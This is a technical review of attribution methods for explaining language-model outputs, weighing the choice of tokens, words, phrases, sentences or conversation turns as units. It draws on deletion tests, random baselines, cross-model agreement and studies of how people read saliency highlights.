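The usual sampling limit in the SHAP library is 2n + 2,048 altered prompts for n units. For ten units, that is more than the 1,024 possible subsets, so the scores can be calculated exactly. For 100 units, the limit is 2,248, and generating ten answers to each prompt would take 22,480 requests. CafGa uses fewer samples to shorten the wait, which makes the scores less accurate when there are many units. Using only ten answers per prompt adds further error. If the true probability of passing the test is 50%, the share of ten independent answers that pass has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

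To evaluate the tool, Boyle and colleagues had ten people create explanations for five kinds of task, including sentiment, questions that combine several facts, and long articles. Four other people, all with machine-learning experience, then chose the most helpful of three explanations in each of ten sets. They chose the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and SHAP's partition explainer's 8%. The human-made explanations were chosen most often, 75% of the time, for questions that combine several facts.

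Four judges are too few for precise percentages. The comparison also changed the scoring method along with the units, since the human-made versions used CafGa's Shapley estimates. Running those estimates on MExGen's units would show how much the human boundaries helped. People without machine-learning experience rated CafGa 3.0 out of 7 for ease of use, while those with experience rated it 5.0. Both groups still found it helpful for understanding the model (6.3 and 5.8).

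### Units from grammar and program structure

Unit boundaries can also come from the structure of the input, such as the grammatical trees that SyntaxShap uses. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the example "sort the list in descending order", where SyntaxShap keeps "descending order" together. They note that SyntaxShap cannot handle program code, because it needs a natural-language parser, and that it does not explain a whole answer at once.

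FeatureSHAP explains models that write or summarise code. It treats parts of the task as units, such as a requirement in a prompt or a statement in a program. An input of 200 tokens might have only eight such parts, which reduces the number of subsets from about 10⁶⁰ to 256.

For code, a parser separates the function's declaration from each of its top-level statements, giving the same result every time. For written instructions, FeatureSHAP uses GPT-4.1 mini to divide the text and checks that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original exactly. Vitale and colleagues repeated this division ten times for each of 1,140 prompts. On average, 86% of the runs gave the most common division, but for the least stable prompt only 20% did. When the division varies, two explanations of the same prompt may have different scores simply because their units differ.

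The model's divisions were close to a person's, scoring 0.121 on a measure of disagreement that runs from 0 to 1. Cutting at the end of each sentence scored 0.259. The person was one of the researchers, so other programmers might draw the boundaries elsewhere.

#### Whole features against summed tokens

Vitale and colleagues also compared scoring a feature as a unit with adding up its token scores. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, for example about zebras navigating caves, and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. A good method should give the inserted sentence almost no credit. All scores for a prompt add up to 1. The table shows the inserted sentence's average share under FeatureSHAP and under TokenSHAP, a method that scores tokens:

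| Model | Writing code: whole feature | Summed tokens | Summarising code: whole feature | Summed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.034 | 0.097 |

Scoring the whole feature gave a lower share in every case. One likely reason is that removing single tokens leaves fragments of the irrelevant sentence, which can affect the output even when the full sentence does not. Small positive errors in many token scores can also add up. However, the selection of cases favours whole features, because it guarantees no effect only when the complete sentence, rather than part of it, is removed from the full prompt.

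Giving irrelevant text a low score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a language model could nearly pass this test just by reading the prompt and the output. In a harder version of the test, the inserted text came from another prompt in the same dataset. Vitale and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to assign scores after reading the prompt and the output, without testing the model that had produced the output. For code written by GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 mini gave the inserted text an average score of 0.014 and FeatureSHAP gave it 0.025, but the difference was not significant. FeatureSHAP did better in most other cases, though the averages were often close.

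In the FeatureSHAP study, 37 people rated six explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one explanation had a median of 3 for faithfulness. The raters included 18 doctoral students, 8 master's students and 7 people who worked in industry, though Vitale and colleagues call the whole group practitioners. The participants saw no token-level explanations, so the ratings do not show that people prefer larger units.

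### Sentence scores by averaging or by removal

A user who wants sentence scores can remove each sentence or combine the scores of its tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* does both, depending on the attribution method. Gradient and attention methods first produce a table with a score $T_{ab}$ for the influence of each token b on each generated token a. The score of sentence j for a generated sentence i is the average over the block of the table where they meet:

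$$B_{ij}=\frac{1}{|s_i|\,|s_j|}\sum_{a\in s_i}\sum_{b\in s_j}T_{ab}$$

Here |s| is the number of tokens in a sentence. For removal methods, the paper instead replaces the whole sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures the change in the output directly, which takes fewer runs.

Averaging token scores penalises long sentences, just as it penalises words split into many tokens. Suppose one sentence has 30 tokens and another has five, and each contains one important token with a score of 3 while the rest score 0. For one generated token, the averages are 0.1 and 0.6, but removing either sentence would change the output by 3 if the effects are additive. Adding the token scores would treat the two sentences equally. The method also averages over the tokens of the generated sentence, but this has no lasting effect because the method later rescales the scores for each generated sentence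 to add up to 1.

The paper's deletion tests allow only an indirect comparison. Across four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and three datasets, direct removal did better than averaged integrated gradients in 11 of 12 cases and tied in the other. But these are different attribution methods, and the test deletes sentences the same way the removal method does. On a measure of how evenly the scores cover the necessary sentences of a maths problem, each method did better for two of the four models. Comparing the average and the sum of the same integrated gradients would isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, with no extra model runs.

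#### Sentences in a chain of reasoning

The attribution graph is mainly for explaining answers that a model reaches in several steps. Each sentence of the reasoning is a unit that can receive influence from the prompt and pass it on. The method sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. It then follows every route back to the prompt.

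For example, suppose an answer gets 0.7 of its influence from a reasoning sentence and 0.3 from the second sentence of the prompt, and the reasoning sentence depends entirely on the first sentence of the prompt. The graph assigns 0.7 to the first prompt sentence and 0.3 to the second. An explanation that counts only direct influence would assign 0 to the first sentence, although the answer depends on it most.

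On maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, following these routes raised coverage of the necessary sentences by 40% on average. It also improved every deletion test that the paper reports with its standard settings. However, setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that pushed the model away from its answer. In the paper's experiments, keeping negative scores made the totals unstable.

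### Turns of a conversation

In records of AI agents, even sentences can be too small to show where a claim came from. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) therefore computes attribution on tokens, gives each sentence one score, and then gives each turn of the conversation the score of its highest-scoring sentence. It scores sentences because attention is often high on punctuation and common words, which would add noise to individual token scores.

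Taking the maximum suits long tool results in which a single line matters, because an average would dilute that line's score with hundreds of others. But a longer turn is also more likely to contain a sentence that scores high by chance, just as a word with many subwords is more likely to contain a subword that does.

Tokengeist repeats the search backwards from the three highest-scoring turns until it reaches something that a user or the system instructions supplied. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single round of attribution points to the preceding tool result, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. Repeating the search leads to the turn where the agent decided the customer was eligible, and then to the customer's stated health reason.

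Tang and colleagues tested repeated search on 3,970 passages from 685 conversations. A single round of attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, while repeated search found 82% to 94%. Both versions used the same attribution methods and units, so the gain came from repeating the search. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked only a sample of them.

### When a sentence is too large

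A sentence score can direct a reader to the right place in a contract without showing how the model used it. For example, "The policy does not cover flood damage unless the owner has bought extra cover" could score high whether the model used the whole condition or only "flood damage". The difference matters if the model's answer was wrong. Removing "not" and "unless" separately would help to distinguish the two cases, but each removal would also change the sentence's meaning or break its grammar, so the results need more careful interpretation than the result of removing the full sentence.

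For most long prompts, it makes sense to start by removing one sentence at a time. The user can then split the sentences with the highest and lowest scores into smaller units, and remove together any sentences that state the same fact. Splitting a few sentences with average scores would show whether phrases with opposing effects are cancelling out. If the method uses Shapley values, regrouping the text changes how it divides credit, so scores from the two rounds are not directly comparable.

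## Testing word and phrase explanations on models and readers

A deletion test should be able to show whether words or sentences explain a model better than tokens do. However, deleting "the top 10%" removes a different amount of text for each unit. Take a review of 100 words in five sentences of 20 words each. The tokenizer cuts ten of the words into three pieces and leaves the other 90 whole, which makes 120 tokens, and each sentence contains two of the split words. Suppose that the classifier adds up evidence, that each piece of a split word supplies 1 point, and that all other tokens supply nothing. Even if every unit has exactly the right score, the results differ:

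| What the test deletes | Tokens removed | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of tokens | 12 | 12 |
| Top 10% of words | 30 | 30 |
| Top 10% of sentences (half a sentence, rounded up to one) | 24 | 6 |

The word explanation seems far better than the token explanation, although the two contain the same information. The sentence explanation is useless here because it gives all five sentences the same score. Yet deleting any one sentence lowers the output by 6, while deleting 12 random tokens lowers it by only 3 on average.

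### Equal budgets and common units

One remedy is to remove the same amount of text for every explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does this when it compares single tokens, pairs of interacting tokens and pairs of interacting spans. The number of tokens in the top span pairs determines how many are removed for the other two types. For example, if the top three span pairs cover 14 tokens, the test removes top tokens or token pairs until it reaches 14 tokens.

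In the review above, a budget of 12 tokens covers the top 12 tokens or the top four words, and either choice lowers the output by 12. With a budget of 24 tokens, the token explanation lowers it by 24 and the sentence explanation by 6. When effects are additive, larger units can never do better than tokens under an equal budget, because a token explanation can always select the same text or text with a larger effect.

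Larger units can work better than single words when several words carry the same evidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a Portuguese command asking for notifications about calendar events. The model chose the action "calendar_set" with a probability of 0.9999, and removing any single word left the decision unchanged. Removing a phrase that contains all the redundant words could reveal what the model relied on.

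Another remedy is to convert every explanation to the same unit before the test. For example, one can add token scores into word scores, give each word in a phrase the phrase's score, and then delete whole words in order of score. This removes the advantage of unit size, but it tests only how well each explanation ranks words, and ignores whether a phrase explanation shows that words act together.

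Rankings of many small units are also sensitive to noise. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* suggests that this is why its method, Grad-ELLM, did less well on tests that delete or insert words in ranked order. Grad-ELLM's heat maps spread importance over many words, so small errors can easily swap neighbours in the ranking.

### Random baselines of equal size

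To compare an explanation with random sets of equal size, ICE, the framework of Basu and Chakraborty, calculates how much of the original prediction survives after deleting or replacing everything except the selected tokens r:

$$\text{NSR}(r)=\frac{s(r\text{ alone})-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$

Here, s is the model's score for its prediction and ∅ is an empty text. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50, so the two words preserve 79% of the signal (0.22/0.28). ICE repeats the calculation with 50 random pairs of words. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

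A single very short text gives only weak evidence in this comparison. Five words contain only ten possible pairs, so if each word is one token and the commas are left out, about five of the 50 random pairs will be "gorgeous" and "seductive" themselves. Even the best possible pair would then beat only about 90% of the random pairs. Its p-value would be about 6/51, or 0.118, because the calculation adds 1 to both the number of random pairs that do at least as well and the total. Basu and Chakraborty instead average over 500 texts per dataset.

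Comparison with random sets can reveal weak explanations that look good on raw scores. Across seven models, four English datasets and two attribution methods, 18 of 56 combinations had win rates below 50% when the test deleted tokens, and 14 of those 18 used gradient scores. In a separate test on reasoning steps, Basu and Chakraborty applied two pass criteria, a raw comprehensiveness score above 0.5 and a win rate above 55%. The two criteria gave different results in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those cases only the raw score passed. For Llama 70B on film reviews, the raw score was 0.86 but the win rate was 20%, because removing random steps usually did even more damage.

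The filler still affects the results after the size is matched. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% when the test deleted the other tokens and 42.6% when it replaced them with tokens from other texts. Switching between deletion and replacement moved 5 of 28 results across the 55% threshold.

A fair baseline for phrase explanations would also draw random spans with the same lengths as the selected phrases. Five adjacent words often form a readable fragment, which five scattered words rarely do, so a phrase may score higher than scattered words merely because it is readable. The MAFEX study of Turkish used random groups of tokens for a similar purpose.

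Win rates for tokens and sentences cannot be compared directly, because each has its own baseline. In a small test on 50 maths problems, removing the selected parts of DeepSeek-R1-7B's reasoning gave a necessity score of 0.13 for tokens and 0.80 for whole steps. For Qwen3-0.6B, the scores were 0.48 for tokens and 0.08 for steps. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the choice of unit size can change the result. A direct comparison would require removing equal amounts of text and using the same random baseline for both units.

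### Models agree more on sentences than on words

Units also affect whether an explanation of one model applies to another. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied this using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and BoolQ, a set of passages with true-or-false questions. They removed one sentence at a time from each prompt and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true". For every pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation between the two sets of changes, which is 1 if the changes are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. They repeated this for 10,000 sampled words per model.

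| Median over pairs of models | Removing sentences | Removing words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the answer | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Agreement between removal scores | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Agreement between average attention weights (open models) | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| How well one model's attention predicts another's removal scores | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The fall from 0.451 to 0.168 does not show that word scores are less faithful. Suppose a sentence contains two clues, and one model uses only the first while another uses only the second. Removing the sentence changes both outputs by the same amount, so the models agree on the sentence. They disagree on the words, but both word explanations are correct because each removal score measures the change in one model's output.

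Open models distribute attention very similarly, but attention is almost useless for predicting the effect of removing a sentence or a word. High agreement between explanations is therefore not evidence that they are faithful.

Part of the fall could come from noise, since removing one word usually changes the output less than removing a sentence. Chlenski and colleagues found an agreement of 0.175 after shuffling the sentence scores and at least 0.913 when they repeated the measurements. The figure for words looks like chance compared with 0.175, but confirming this would require shuffling the word scores too. In the open models, agreement on the size of the change in the internal state was still moderate for words (0.538, compared with 0.843 for sentences). Agreement on how closely that change pointed towards "true" or "false" fell from 0.201 for sentences to 0.019 for words.

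Sentences are the safer unit for someone who can study only an open model, but they are not reliable. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. In the other prompts, they were correct 47% of the time.

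### An early comparison of tokens and sentences

In 2021, Zafar and colleagues compared token and sentence explanations of BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both, on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They trained each classifier twice with different random starting weights. They argued that a robust method should explain the two versions the same way, because their predictions are nearly the same. To measure agreement, they took the top 25% of tokens or sentences from each explanation and divided the number of shared units by the number that appeared in at least one of the two sets.

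With SHAP, the median overlap was higher for sentences in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. All four exceptions were on Wikipedia articles. For BERT on film reviews, the top sentences were identical in 53% of cases and the top tokens in none.

They also compared each trained classifier with an untrained one. A good method should explain the two differently, so the overlap should be low. Sentences had less overlap than tokens in 10 of 12 cases. However, this comparison lacks a random baseline, and the number of units affects the result. Suppose a review has eight sentences and 200 tokens. If both rankings were random, the top two sentences would have no overlap in 15 of 28 cases, so the median overlap would be 0%. For the top 50 tokens, it would be about 14%. Sentences could therefore pass this test more easily even if the scores were meaningless. Chance explains much less of the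 first result, since random rankings would give the same top two sentences in only 1 of 28 cases.

Sentence explanations also changed less than token explanations when Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same text. In all 12 cases, the overlap between runs was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. This is largely because SHAP's usual sample limit allows it to test every subset of ten sentences but only a tiny fraction of the subsets of 200 tokens. When they computed sentence scores by adding up token scores instead of removing whole sentences, the sentence scores often varied more between runs than the token scores did.

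#### Highlighting for human readers

Zafar and colleagues then asked people to label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Each person saw plain text, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. Both kinds of highlighting covered about 10% of the tokens, although one long sentence can exceed that share.

| Highlighting | Film reviews: accuracy | Time | Wikipedia: accuracy | Time |
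|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 2,111 s | 62% | 2,292 s |
| Words | 80% | 2,084 s | 61% | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 84% | 2,104 s | 65% | 2,047 s |

Sentences did better than words on both tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's phrase "significantly better" suggests. The p-values for the difference in accuracy were 0.03 and 0.10, and neither met the threshold of 0.017 that Zafar and colleagues had set to allow for several comparisons. On film reviews, people were most accurate with no highlighting.

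The participants also guessed the true label rather than the classifier's answer, so a highlight could help them without being faithful to the classifier. The annotators in the HEDGE study did guess the classifier's answer, but they saw only the top phrase. Neither design shows whether readers understand the scores themselves.

### How readers misjudge correct scores

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether readers take saliency colours at face value. They showed people sentences in which a darker red meant a higher score, and asked them to rate how important one word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. If readers took the colours at face value, only the colour should affect their ratings.

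The first two studies used random scores, so that words that looked important would not systematically score high. Fifty people rated words in English reviews, and 25 German speakers rated words in a fact-checking task. In a third study, 60 people saw integrated gradients scores for English reviews. A statistical model separated the effect of colour from the effects of other properties and allowed for people who generally gave high or low ratings.

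| Influence on the rating, apart from the score | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Number of sentences already seen | yes | yes | no |
| Score's rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Strength of the word's sentiment | yes | not tested | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
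| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |

"No" means that the study found no significant effect. The third study split its 9,000 ratings among three displays, so it had only about 3,000 for ordinary colouring and may have missed weaker effects. Colour had by far the strongest influence in the first study, but word length mattered in all three.

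In the first study, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rose because longer words have a larger coloured area behind them. They are less sure why ratings then fell. In German, ratings levelled off at around 15 letters instead of falling. Readers' own opinions also affected their ratings. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they did not see why punctuation would be important.

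Merging subwords into one word changes the size of the coloured area. If a tokenizer splits "unconvincing" into four pieces, a reader sees either four short coloured boxes or one box of 12 letters. Readers could misjudge the word's score even if it is the exact sum of the pieces' scores. Schuff and colleagues tested only whole words, so the effect of showing the pieces separately is unknown.

#### Bars and corrected colours

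Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the third study. One replaced the colours with a bar for each word, drawn in a separate area and with a fixed top and bottom. Every bar had the same width, and the effect of word length disappeared.

The other remedy used the results of the first study to predict how readers would misjudge each word, then made the colour lighter or darker to compensate. Ratings no longer drifted as people saw more sentences, but the effect of word length was replaced by a different distortion that was just as large. Neither display removed most of the other effects, including that of a score's rank.

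Bars are a better way to show word scores than corrected colours. Corrected colours no longer match the scores, so a reader cannot use them to check whether one word scored twice as high as another. The correction is also based on how one group of people rated short English reviews, and other readers may make different errors.

### The influence of neighbouring words

A reader who sees separate scores for "New" and "York" may not judge them separately. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences and measured how the colour of the words on either side affected the ratings. Of the 100 participants, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores from a model presented as a fact checker. Two neighbouring words counted as a phrase if they formed a small grammatical unit and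 appeared together unusually often.

With random scores, readers' rating of a word shifted towards the score of the word to its left if both were in the same phrase. If "New" was dark red and "York" had a medium colour, readers rated "York" as more important than its colour justified. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect. In "New York since its IPO", a dark "since" made "York" seem less important. A right neighbour within the phrase had no significant effect.

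With SHAP scores, the pattern changed: right neighbours within a phrase pulled the rating towards their own score when the rated word had a low score, and pushed it away when the rated word had a medium score. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words are related, unlike random scores. In both experiments, neighbouring words affected ratings differently depending on whether they were in the same phrase, but the direction of the effect was too inconsistent to support a simple correction. The word's own colour had a much stronger effect than its neighbours.

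Jacovi and colleagues question whether word-level highlighting should remain the standard, but they did not test phrase scores. Giving "New York" one score would prevent "New" from distorting the rating of "York", but it would create a larger coloured area. A useful next study would show readers the same explanation with coloured words, coloured phrases and equal-width bars, then ask them how important the phrase and each of its words were.

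### Preferences for certain words and positions

An attribution method can distort the scores before anyone sees them. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on artificial texts with random labels. Each text had 20 tokens, such as a random sequence of full stops and commas. Since there was nothing to learn, the highest-scoring token should be equally likely to appear in any position. They trained each model ten times and measured how far six methods' results differed from this even distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1.

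On sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients had a position bias of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, and for ModernBERT they strongly favoured the start of the text. LIME had a position bias of 0.23 for BERT and 0.07 for ModernBERT. Plain gradients also had the strongest preference for particular symbols in one of the other datasets, at 0.56 for ModernBERT. These preferences are not necessarily errors, because even a model trained on random labels may react more to some positions than to others. But the methods gave different results for the same models, so the models can't account for all of the bias.

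Larger units do not necessarily solve the problem. Kamp and colleagues also trained the models to recognise statements about cause and effect, using three-sentence texts in all six possible orders. Across these orders, the sentence containing the highest-scoring token should come first, second and third equally often. For BERT, it came last somewhat too often, especially in texts without a causal statement. Adding up token scores would carry such a bias into the sentence scores. Similarly, if a method gives full stops high scores, adding up token scores would raise the scores of the units that contain them.

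Standard deletion tests failed to detect the bias in the artificial data. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, because the models were guessing and their predictions hardly changed no matter what the test removed. When every method scores near zero, the model may not have learned the task, so it helps to check its accuracy before comparing explanations.

### Why human highlights cannot choose the aggregation rule

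Researchers often want to know whether to take the sum, mean or maximum of a word's subword scores. Choosing the rule that agrees best with human highlights can favor a rule for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose an attribution method gives every token the same uninformative score of 1. The sum then ranks words split into several tokens first. These tend to be rare words, so if the annotators marked rare, descriptive words such as "unconvincing", the sum will agree well with their highlights. The mean and maximum will give every word the same score and do no better than chance.

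Agreement with people is also a poor guide to faithfulness on real data. Basu and Chakraborty compared the two on e-SNLI, where annotators had marked the important words. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation between an explanation's overlap with these words and its win rate was never stronger than 0.04. The samples were large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14 most of the time, so a weak relationship remains possible.

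A deletion test can't settle the choice of rule on its own either, because the best rule depends on whether the test limits the number of words or tokens removed. In the earlier example, "unconvincing" has four tokens with a sum of 0.60 and a mean of 0.15, while "terrible" is one token with a score of 0.40. If effects are additive and the test removes one word, the sum does better because it chooses "unconvincing". If the test instead removes four tokens, and the text also contains three single-token words with scores of 0.20 each, the mean does better. It chooses "terrible" and those three words, which lowers the output by 1.00, compared with 0.60 for removing "unconvincing".

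Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding first what the word scores should predict. If the aim is to predict the effect of removing a word, they can remove each whole word in turn, record the change in the output, and see which rule's scores come closest to those changes.
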